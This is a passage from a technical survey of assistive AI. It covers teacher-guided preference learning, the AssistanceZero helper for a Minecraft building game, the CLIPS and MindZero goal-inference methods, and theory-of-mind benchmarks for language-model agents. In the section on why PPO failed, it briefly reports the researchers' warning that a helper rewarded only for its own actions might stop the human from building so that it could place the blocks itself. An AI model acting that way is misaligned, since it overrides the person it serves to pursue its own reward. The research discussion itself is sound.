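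A teacher can also be wrong about the learner. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) simulated four teachers that took turns teaching a robot by showing it a better and a worse example. Each teacher knew only about its own lessons, so it sometimes taught what the robot had already learned from another teacher. The robot needed about 1.1 lessons per reward feature, compared with 0.8 when the teachers always knew what it had learned and 1.6 when it chose its own questions.

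The number fell to 0.95 when the robot began each of the teacher's turns by showing a pair of examples it could already rank. It chose the pair that would best correct the teacher's false beliefs about the robot. In a study with 101 people, showing such pairs also brought the robot's final belief closer to the true reward, but the effects were small.

### Teaching that emerges from training

A teacher can also learn through training which demonstrations to give, without a researcher specifying them. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, gave a simulated teacher an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own trajectory. Suppose the goal is to have a blue block next to a green one, and the green block starts close to a red one, with the blue block further away. Moving the blue block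 over leaves it unclear whether it belongs next to green or red, whereas moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear. The learner got a similar bonus, and the pair learned faster than with ordinary demonstrations, especially when there were few demonstrations.

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) used no such bonus. It trained two neural networks together, a principal that was given the task and an assistant that wasn't. The agents had ten moves to collect objects of a target kind on a 5-by-5 grid that held two kinds. Both received a reward of 1 for each target object collected and −1 for each object of the other kind. They could communicate only by moving.

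The table shows the average joint reward on new layouts, first with no penalty for the principal's moves and then with a penalty of 0.4 per move.

| Team | Free moves | Costly moves |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Trained pair | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Assistant told the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When its moves were penalized, the principal earned only 0.4 of the 3.6 itself. It moved just enough to reveal the target, and sometimes revealed it by staying still. The comparison with the memoryless assistant shows that much of the gain came from remembering the principal's earlier moves.

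The agents behaved differently under other conditions. When they could see only neighbouring squares, the assistant followed the principal until it saw a revealing move. In another version, the assistant already knew the target half the time and the principal received a small penalty for moving, so the principal had little reason to volunteer information. An assistant that didn't know the target walked into the principal's view, which served as a question. The principal then went to look at the object, and took one more step toward it only if the assistant should collect it.

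Finally, ten people took the principal's place in a version where the agents saw images of the grid. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the trained pairs averaged 4.6. In 12 per cent of games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong kind of object. Excluding these games raised the average to 4.7, which suggests that the assistant coordinated well with people once it had identified the target. This comparison with the trained pairs slightly favours the games with people, because the trained pairs' average still included any mistakes they made.

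Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to conventions the two networks had developed together. In the version with limited vision, for instance, a trained pair tended to start every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. They suggest training each assistant with many different principals, so it cannot rely on one principal's habits.

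## Building in Minecraft: inferring one goal among 10^400

The assistants in the previous section chose between a few possible goals, such as soup and salad, but someone helping to build a house has no such list. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. Their task, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20.

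### A house that only one player can see

The game takes place in an 11-by-10-by-10 grid. Each of its 1,100 cells holds one of ten block types, including air. On every turn, each player can do nothing, move one cell, or place or break a block within reach. The human sees the target house, but the helper does not. The run ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 turns.

The players share one reward function. Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current state s into the target house θ. The reward for moving to a new state s′ is

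R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

so a correct change earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. (Laidlaw and colleagues print the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes.)

The helper therefore knows the form of the reward function and has to infer only the blueprint. It starts out knowing much more about the reward than the observer in the rescue task, which had to infer how much each activity mattered. The game cannot represent a person who cares more about the front door than the back wall.

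The helper can do some jobs with little knowledge of the blueprint. Suppose a cell at ground level holds dirt, and the helper thinks the target has planks there with probability 0.4, stone with 0.3, air with 0.2 and dirt with 0.1. Breaking the dirt is correct unless the target has dirt there, so it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Filling the hole with planks is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The helper should therefore dig and leave the filling to the human. A foundation consists mostly of such cells, but a decoration requires knowing exactly which block goes where.

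(An appendix to the paper gives the reward for putting the wrong type of block in a cell that needs some block as 0, not −1. That doesn't follow from the definition of d, and it would change the decision here, because placing planks would then be worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.)

### Too many houses to score

Bayesian inverse planning would have to score every possible house, which would take more than 10^380 years at a billion houses per second. Newer algorithms for assistance games don't solve this problem. The running time of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method grows in proportion to the number of goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that AssistanceZero works in practice but has no guarantee of optimal play. Their own algorithms have guarantees, but their running time also grows with the number of goals.

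Most of the 10^400 possibilities are arrangements of blocks that nobody would build. Laidlaw and colleagues used houses that people had built in an earlier study as targets, scaling them down where necessary, and kept separate houses for training and testing. The helper could learn what houses have in common, but it could not succeed by memorising the training houses. For example, walls tend to continue in a straight line and end at the same height, so a few blocks provide evidence about many others.

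The helper represents its belief as a separate set of probabilities for each cell, which takes 11,000 numbers with ten block types. The reward for changing a block depends only on what belongs in that cell, so the helper can calculate the expected reward by averaging over ten block types instead of 10^400 houses.

Separate probabilities for each cell don't show how the cells are related. Suppose a row of eight roof cells is either all wood or all stone, with equal probability. The helper gives each cell a 50 per cent chance of being wood, just as it would for a random mixture. The relationship affects these probabilities only when new evidence arrives. If the human places one wood block and the helper has learned that roofs usually match, its probability of wood should rise in the other seven cells too. If it rises to 0.95, placing wood in any of those cells is worth 0.9 on average, up from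 zero before the human's move.

### Prediction and planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing against itself. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating possible moves, which requires knowing the result of each move and whether it leads to a win. In the building game, the helper doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so a neural network predicts both.

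The network takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs:

- the probability of each block type in each cell of the target;
- the probability of each action the human might take next;
- the value of the current situation;
- a first suggestion of what the helper should do.

The helper then runs a tree search:

1. Starting from the current history h, choose the helper action a with the highest score
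   Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).
   Here Q is the average value found so far, π is the network's suggestion, N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, and N(h) is the total for all actions. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.
2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Calculate the expected reward from the predicted blocks and add both actions to the history.
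4. Repeat until the search reaches a history it hasn't seen, and use the network to estimate its value.
5. Use the result to update the averages for the actions that led there.

The search did this 100 times per move during training and 20 times during testing. After each imagined human action, the network made new predictions from the longer history, so the search could find that it was better for the helper to work elsewhere until the human had placed the first roof block.

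In this game, the reward splits into one part from the human's changes to the blocks and one from the helper's. Laidlaw and colleagues use this split to make the search less noisy. They calculate the human's part using the belief after the human's action, because that action is evidence about the house. They calculate the helper's part using the belief before the human's action, because the helper acts at the same time, without seeing it.

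Training consists of playing many games with a simulated human and adjusting the network after each batch. The target house is known in each simulated game, so the correct block for every cell is too, and the network learns to give these blocks a high probability. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions would approach the Bayesian probabilities for each cell. The network learns these from examples, without the explicit formula for the human's actions that inverse planning uses to calculate them.

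The block predictions tended to fit the most recent training houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the network for moving far from its earlier predictions. In a separate set of tests, the helper built 25 per cent of the target with this penalty and 18 per cent without it. A helper with no memory of earlier turns built nothing useful.

### Why ordinary policy learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. An agent trained with PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but it hardly helped when the house was hidden.

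The table shows results from 1,000 test games with a simulated human. The changes to PPO accumulate from row to row.

| Helper | Target completed by the pair | Human placements and breakages | Target built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Also trained to choose the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
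| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Early in training, almost every block the helper places is wrong. Even in a cell that needs a block, a random choice among nine solid types has an expected reward of 1/9 − 8/9, or about −0.78. The clearest training signal PPO gets is therefore to stop building. Later signals are too noisy to reverse this, because the shared reward also depends on what the human does, and even sensible guesses about the house are sometimes wrong.

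Rewarding the helper only for its own actions reduced the noise, but the task was no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a helper might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

They think PPO failed because it had to learn prediction and action at the same time from a noisy reward. Their results suggest that adding prediction alone is not enough, since the best PPO version's share of the building fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent when they also trained it to predict the target. PPO has no planning step that uses such predictions, whereas AssistanceZero's search uses them to calculate expected rewards. The search matters mainly during training, as the finished helper did just as well when it took actions directly from the network without searching. AssistanceZero also trained for about 8.2 million turns, compared with 4.9 million for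 PPO, but PPO's best result was so low that this probably explains little of the difference.

### Choosing a simulated human

The helper learns to infer the intended house from a person's actions by watching a simulated human, so an unrealistic simulation would teach it to misread real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans of three kinds. Two learned to maximise the reward, one of them using PPO to approximate Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Three used behavioural cloning on 18 recorded games by five people, half of which were played with an experienced human helper. The other three used piKL, a tree search for high-reward actions that starts from the cloned policy and stays close to it.

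The table shows four of the eight. Cross entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a real person's next action, so lower is better. These figures are for people building alone.

| Simulated human | Cross entropy | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
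| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model predicted people's actions worse than a random choice among the roughly 20,000 possible actions, which would score about 10. This is a reason for caution about the many methods that assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour, although a noisier version of the model might have done better. A house can be built efficiently in many different orders, and training a model only for reward does not favour the orders people use.

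Cloning predicted single actions best but built too slowly. A small error leads to a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where the next error is more likely. piKL added some planning and came close to people's speed while losing little accuracy.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a helper with each simulated human and tested each helper with all eight. Helpers trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. The researchers chose a piKL model for their remaining experiments. With that model, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the number of times the simulated human placed or broke a block from 245 to 179.

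None of these human models deliberately teaches the helper. The piKL human plans as if the helper will do nothing, so it teaches only as much as the people in the recordings did. Laidlaw and colleagues justify leaving the helper's beliefs out of the human model by saying that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved some optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal. In the original result, the policy also depends on the robot's belief, which a teacher needs in order to know what the robot has yet to learn.

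Only one of the eight helpers played with real people, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of simulated human matters to real players. For evidence from chatbots, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same chatbot with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. Training with a language model told to play a user brought no detectable benefit, with people preferring the trained chatbot to the original 51 per cent of the time. When the simulated user had learned from real users' messages, the figure was 58 per cent. Using a larger language model for the simulated user helped only if it had learned from real messages.

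### Sixteen people and four conditions

In the final test, 16 participants each built a different house that the helper had not seen in training. The house appeared to them as a transparent blueprint. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a helper trained by imitation. The researchers varied the order to balance out the effect of practice and did not tell participants which helper they had.

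The imitation helper first learned to predict a simulated human's actions without seeing the target, then learned from recordings of an expert helper. This resembles the early stages of training a chatbot. Participants rated the helpers' overall helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
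| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer placements and breakages with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

The imitation helper was a weak baseline. It was trained on only nine recorded games with one expert, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to improve it. They did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage in training chatbots, in which people judge a model's responses. They argue that single moves in this game, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge.

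Participants were impressed by how the helper responded to corrections. In one project video, the helper builds the stone walls one block too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the helper then helps break the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues describe some of the helper's behaviour as understanding pragmatic communication, but the helper could respond this way without interpreting the correction as a lesson. Someone who wanted the block would not have broken it, and since walls in the training houses tend to be level, the other extra blocks are probably unwanted too.

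These results show that the helper acted usefully while uncertain about the house, but not how accurately it inferred the whole target. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how often its block predictions were right, although they could have compared them with the blueprint at every turn. In simulation, the helper built about a quarter of the house, and it could leave the cells it was unsure about to the human. Some of its contribution may also have been digging, which needs little inference. Reporting its contribution by type of job and its prediction accuracy over time would show how much of the house the helper had inferred before the human built it.

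*NOPA* (2023) does include such a measure for its household task, *Online Watch-And-Help*. Each goal is a list of objects and where they should go, and the researchers track the F1 score of the inferred list as the task proceeds. The score would show whether a helper did well by carrying plates but never inferred where the glasses belonged.

### Proposing a few goals at a time

NOPA takes another approach to large sets of goals, using a neural network to propose candidates and inverse planning to reject those that don't fit the person's actions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) applies the same idea to sets of goals that may be infinite. Both methods keep each goal whole, so they could represent an all-wood roof and an all-stone roof as separate possibilities. But if the candidates don't include the right house, a wrong one may look certain, as with a poor list of profiles in the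 rescue task.

One remedy is to keep changing the list of hypotheses. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) helps a person control a robot by using a particle filter, which maintains a limited set of hypotheses and updates it as evidence arrives. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper has to produce its own hypotheses at every step while a person tries to put two coloured blocks together. The helper may have to undo its work if it commits to a hypothesis too early, but if it waits too long, there is little left to do.

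The person's goal may also change. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, criticise standard assistance games for assuming that preferences are fixed and come from a set defined in advance. In their example, a shopper first wants ingredients for a cake and later decides it should be vanilla, serve 12 and contain no dairy. The Minecraft participants had a complete blueprint from the start, so the helper never had to distinguish a correction from a change of mind. Someone designing their own house might break a wall because it was in the wrong place or because they had just decided to put a window there.

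A helper can also assist without inferring the goal. *AvE* (2020) trains helpers to increase a person's *empowerment*, their ability to affect their surroundings. This requires no assumptions about what the person wants, but the method cannot outperform a helper that knows the goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one user this way can also harm a bystander by reducing their influence over what happens next.

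## Keys, gems and instructions: inferring goals from actions and language

The helper in Minecraft had only the human's building actions as evidence. People who work together usually also talk, and one sentence can distinguish goals that would otherwise take many moves to tell apart. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studies an outside observer who watches a human and a robot in a maze and hears what the human asks for.

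The maze contains a red, a yellow, a blue and a green gem, and the human and robot share the goal of getting the human to pick up one of them. Doors block some routes. A key opens one door of its colour and is then used up. The robot can fetch keys, unlock doors and hand things to the human from an adjacent square, but it cannot pick up gems.

### From a goal to a sentence

The model treats the pair as a single agent with one goal and one joint plan, much like the controller in the matching game. Taken literally, this gives the human no reason to speak, because both players already know the plan. Ying and colleagues accept the oddity because it spares the observer from working out what each player thinks the other is thinking. The model has five steps:

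1. The pair has a goal g, with all four gems equally likely.
2. A planner finds the cheapest joint plan for that goal. The players take turns and choose actions by the Boltzmann formula, where an action's Q-value is minus the cost of the cheapest plan that starts with it.
3. The program lists the robot's important jobs in the plan, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door.
4. If there are any such jobs, the human speaks with probability 0.95. If there are none, the probability is 0.05.
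5. A language model, GPT-3 Curie, estimates the probability that someone asking for those jobs would use the human's exact words. Its prompt contains seven examples that pair jobs with sentences.

If u is the instruction and π_g is the plan for goal g, the observer's belief after t steps is

P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) P(u | π_g) Π P(a₁ | π_g) P(a₂ | π_g),

where the product runs over the steps so far and a₁ and a₂ are the human's and the robot's actions. This is Bayesian inverse planning with one extra factor for the instruction. The language model never has to guess the goal. It only rates how well a sentence fits a given plan.

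Suppose the yellow gem is behind a blue door and the red gem is behind a red door, both at the north end of a corridor. The blue and green gems lie in the open to the south. The human takes two steps north. If a wrong step adds 2 to the cost and β is 1, each step has probability 0.88 if the human wants a gem in the north and 0.12 if they want one in the south. After both steps, the observer gives yellow and red a probability of 0.49 each, and the other two 0.01 each. More steps up the corridor would not help the observer tell whether the human wants yellow or red.

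The human then asks the robot for the blue key. Suppose the language model gives this wording a probability of 0.02 if the robot is meant to hand over the blue key, and 0.0001 if it is meant to hand over the red one. Both numbers are small because there are many ways to phrase a request, but only their ratio affects the inference. The odds of yellow against red go from even to 200 to 1, and the probability of yellow rises to 0.995.

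Under the model's assumptions, a human's silence is also evidence about their goal, making each gem that requires no help 19 times more likely relative to gems that require help.

### How people judged the same scenes

Ying and colleagues built six mazes and made 20 scenes from them, each with an instruction at the start. They recruited 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Each person watched ten scenes. Each scene paused at four or five points, and at each pause the person ticked every gem that seemed likely to be the goal.

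In one scene, the human can walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. People and the model both immediately favored the yellow and blue gems, which are nearer the blue door. Someone who wanted the green gem would not have needed help, and someone who wanted the red one would have asked for the red door. It was unclear which of the two gems was the goal until near the end, when the human walked toward the blue one. The instruction therefore narrowed the possible goals before the actions identified the right one, the reverse of the corridor example.

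The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When people heard the instructions but the model did not use them, the correlation fell to 0.87. Ying and colleagues chose the noise level that best fitted people's judgements, but the correlations stayed high over a wide range of settings, so this tuning explains little of the agreement.

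The table shows the average probability given to the true gem.

| Observer | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction helps most at the start and makes almost no difference by the end. An observer who had heard the request learned almost nothing more from the first half of the scene, presumably because that half mostly showed the robot doing what the human had asked. The early information matters for a helper, who has to act before the scene ends, while an observer who only wants to know the goal could wait.

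Ying and colleagues noticed that a human standing idle for a few extra turns could distort the model's inferences. The model also assumes that speakers mention every important job in the best possible plan, but people forget things or leave them out.

### CLIPS: when the assistant does the inferring

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the robot the same kind of model. The program, CLIPS, has to infer the human's goal and then help. It allows for incomplete instructions by assuming that the human mentions a random selection of the important jobs in the plan, which can include jobs the human will do.

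An outside observer should count both players' actions as evidence of the goal, but when the robot is the observer, it should count only the human's. Suppose the robot has waited for three turns because it doesn't yet know what to do. The joint plan has the robot wait with probability 0.9 each turn under a goal that needs no help, and with probability 0.3 under a goal that needs help. If the robot treated its own waiting as evidence, the odds that no help is needed would rise 27-fold, taking the probability from 0.5 to 0.96. The robot would then keep waiting and become even more certain. CLIPS avoids this by leaving the factor for the robot's actions out of the product.

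The cooks in Overcooked did treat their own moves as evidence, which helped them agree on how to divide the work. In CLIPS, the human already knows the goal, and the robot chooses its moves based on its own guesses about that goal.

To choose an action, CLIPS works out how much effort each action would require from the pair under each possible goal and averages these amounts, weighted by the goals' probabilities. In one maze, the human asks for a red door to be opened, and there are two. Only one leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS opens it without needing to know which gem the human wants. In another maze, the human asks for a single red key, but the route to the red gem has two red doors, so CLIPS fetches two red keys.

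The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator. In one household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that this means three of each. For comparison, 100 people judged the maze problems. In the table, precision is the share of chosen jobs that were right, recall is the share of right jobs that were chosen, and plan length is relative to CLIPS.

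| Maze problems | Probability of true gem | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction follower | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

A random guess among four gems would score 0.25, so the actions alone revealed very little. This is partly because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to vary in how much the actions and the instruction each revealed. The household results followed the same pattern. CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the instruction alone and 0.25 from the actions alone. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, was given only the last frame of each scene and is now several generations old,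 so its score is of historical interest.

CLIPS has two limits that matter for larger tasks. It scores every goal on its list, which becomes too slow when the list is long. Its averaging rule also never favors asking a question, because it compares actions as if the goal were about to become known anyway. An assistant that planned for how its beliefs might change could recognize that asking "which door?" is sometimes worth a turn.

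### MindZero: learning to propose goals

Inverse planning has to run a planner for each candidate goal after every move. *MindZero* moves this work into training. It trains a small vision-language model to look at the actions so far and list a few candidate goals with probabilities. After training, the model does this in one pass, without a planner.

The usual way to train such a model would be to show it people's true goals, which nobody has for ordinary behaviour. MindZero instead rewards the model when its candidates explain what the person did. If the model proposes goals m₁ to m_N with probabilities q₁ to q_N, the reward is

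Σ qᵢ log [P(actions | mᵢ) P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first sum is high when the proposed goals make the observed actions probable and were plausible before the actions were seen. The second is an entropy bonus for spreading probability over several goals. For a given list of distinct goals, the reward is highest when the q's equal the probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

Suppose that the observed moves have probability 0.08 if the person wants to join the orange and yellow blocks, and 0.02 if they want to join the green and yellow ones. The two goals are equally likely beforehand, so we can ignore the prior. Bayes' rule gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward for that answer is −2.30. Being certain of orange scores −2.53, and so does an undecided answer of 0.5 and 0.5. Without the entropy bonus, the certain answer would still score −2.53 but the Bayesian one would drop to −2.80, so training would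 teach the model to be overconfident. (As written, the formula would give an even better score for listing the orange goal twice, so the training has to merge or forbid duplicates.)

MindZero needs no labelled goals, but it does need a way to predict how a person with a given goal would act. A planner does this in the block task. In a household task, a much larger language model does it and also estimates how plausible each goal is. If the planner or language model is wrong about people, MindZero will learn the same errors.

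Simulated agents come with labels, which *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses to train a network. Its simulated pedestrians each walk alone to one of 24 destinations, some of which they may wrongly believe to be closed. The network first predicts a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses these and the path so far to predict the destination. A user can therefore edit a belief and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed lowered its predicted probability, although not in a simple way. Doering and colleagues used Bayesian inverse planning as an approximate upper bound on accuracy, because their pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, as inverse planning assumes. Learned methods are more useful when nobody can write down a good model of the person, or when there is no time to run it.

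### The block task and the cost of bad timing

MindZero's main test takes place on a 10-by-10 grid with up to 20 obstacles and eight objects of different colours. A simulated human wants to put two objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible goals. The human fetches the nearer object first and carries it to the other, pausing after every step while carrying. The human also acts at random 15 per cent of the time, to make its behaviour less regular. At every step the helper proposes two goals, and it tries to fetch whichever object the human will not fetch.

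The measure of success is

speedup = (time without help / time with help) − 1.

A human who takes 30 turns alone and 24 with help has a speedup of 25 per cent, which means the job takes a fifth fewer turns.

Whether the helper should guess the goal or watch first depends on how long watching takes. Suppose the pair needs 20 turns if the helper goes for the right object immediately and 32 if it goes for the wrong one and gets in the way. With two equally likely objects, guessing at once gives an average speedup of 22 per cent. If four turns of watching would reveal the right object and delay the finish to turn 24, waiting gives a speedup of 25 per cent, which is slightly better. If watching took eight turns, the speedup would be only 7 per cent, so guessing would be better.

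The table shows the speedup in the block task and in *Online Watch-And-Help*, the household task from the previous section. The small models are Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, and the version for the block task can also read images.

| Model proposing the goals | Blocks | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Small model, MindZero | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% |
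| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

In the block task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash kept changing their predictions, so the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. But the comparison was unequal, because MindZero's instructions included the fact that the human always fetches the nearer object first, while the untrained models' instructions did not. The large models also had to answer without extended reasoning to keep up with the game. The household result is therefore the better guide, and MindZero's advantage over Gemini 3 Flash was small there.

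The researchers also removed parts of the training for the household task. With a single goal instead of a list of ten, the speedup fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent because the helper committed to a goal before it had enough evidence. Without the entropy bonus, the speedup fell to 5.2 per cent, as the overconfidence in the orange-block example would suggest. Removing the check on whether goals were plausible reduced the speedup by only 2.1 points. This check is meant to stop the model from proposing a goal that includes every object in the house, which would make almost any action look sensible.

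Twelve people each did four household tasks in the simulator. The untrained small model sped them up by 2.6 per cent, MindZero by 19.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4 per cent. The last two did not differ significantly (p = 0.24), but with standard errors above 6 points, the study could not have detected a modest difference. The study does show that the benefit of training on unlabelled behaviour carried over from simulated people to real ones.

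### Answering questions about an agent

Many researchers instead test goal inference by asking questions. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested their scalable Bayesian planner, the method from the first section that adds up log probability ratios step by step, on MMToM-QA. This test has 134 videos of a person looking for something in a simulated flat, with 600 two-choice questions about what the person wants or believes.

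The planner gets its action probabilities from a large language model, corrected by a small one. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model on records of people's actions in the simulator, then compared it with its untrained self:

P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_trained(action) / P_untrained(action).

If training doubled the small model's probability for "walk to the cabinet", the large model's probability for that action also doubles before rescaling. This combines the large model's general knowledge with the small model's task-specific behavior, without retraining the large model.

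The planner answered 81.3 per cent of the questions correctly when it used a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The previous best method scored 76.7 per cent and people scored 93.0. The small model's correction helped most on goals, where it raised accuracy from 60.0 to 77.1 per cent, compared with a rise from 82.0 to 87.1 on beliefs.

Answering these questions is much easier than being a helper. The person in the video acts alone, the question supplies both candidate answers, and slow answers aren't penalised. *MindZero* left two comparable methods out of its assistance tests because they were too slow to keep up. Its results also show that a model can do well on the questions without being much use as a helper. *MindZero*'s training made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters one of the best at MMToM-QA, but the same base model achieved a speedup of only 4.3 per cent as a household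 helper. The paper attributes this to poor examples used to teach the model the format for listing goals.

### Acting on what a partner knows

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both skills on the same tasks in *EnactToM*. Teams of language-model agents, usually three, work in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only certain rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. In a typical task, one agent knows which cabinet an object belongs in, but only another agent can reach it. Half of the tasks are fully cooperative, and the rest add private side goals. An agent mainly has to infer what its partners know and still need to be told, rather than what they want.

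The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so a failure should come from poor coordination, not trouble with doors or furniture. At the end of each run, they asked the agents what their partners knew. The table shows each model's average success rate on the standard tasks, then on the hard ones.

| Model | Completed the task | Answered the belief questions |
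|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2%, 6.7% | 27.5%, 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5%, 4.2% | 27.5%, 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5%, 3.3% | 17.5%, 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5%, 5.0% | 34.2%, 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8%, 5.8% | 5.0%, 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8%, 3.3% | 21.7%, 31.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5%, 8.3% | 0.0%, 36.7% |

No model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

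The hard tasks fit that description, with averages of 5 per cent for completion and 45 per cent for the questions. But on the standard tasks both averages are about 19 per cent, and the two Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. The gap on the hard tasks may be largely due to how the researchers made them. They had a program write new tasks modelled mostly on ones that language models had failed to complete. This selected for tasks that were hard to complete but not for hard questions, and every model scored higher on the questions for the hard tasks than on those for the standard tasks. The samples are also small. The percentages fit 40 tasks in each set, although the paper describes sets of 150. For the last three models in the table, some runs were missing and counted as failures.

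The transcripts are more convincing than the averages. The researchers read 40 failures, and 37 were breakdowns in coordination. One agent told its partner which cabinet was right only after the partner had put the object in the wrong one. Another opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. A third kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. A helper could make any of these mistakes even if it had inferred the goal perfectly.

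Newer tests suggest that the difficulty depends a good deal on the model. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a language model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. If each player knows the other's profession, they should pick the word that suits both. If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should pick the second player's word, since they both know that profession but not the first player's. If neither knows the other's profession, they should pick the unrelated word.

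Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly in the first two cases. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them small, succeeded only 20 to 30 per cent of the time in the second, typically because the first player failed to account for its partner's lack of information. When neither player had the information, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge. Gemini had some advantage because Rocca and colleagues used it to write the word lists, so the lists reflected its own associations with each profession.

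A helper at home also has to notice when nobody needs it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) test this in *MindHelper*, where an agent must watch a changing scene continuously, track what each person believes, and step in only when someone needs help. Their system, MindClaw, keeps an explicit table of each person's beliefs. It reached 36.6 per cent intervention precision and 14.4 per cent task accuracy, while vision-language models working directly from the scene stayed below 12.1 per cent on precision and 3.8 per cent on accuracy.
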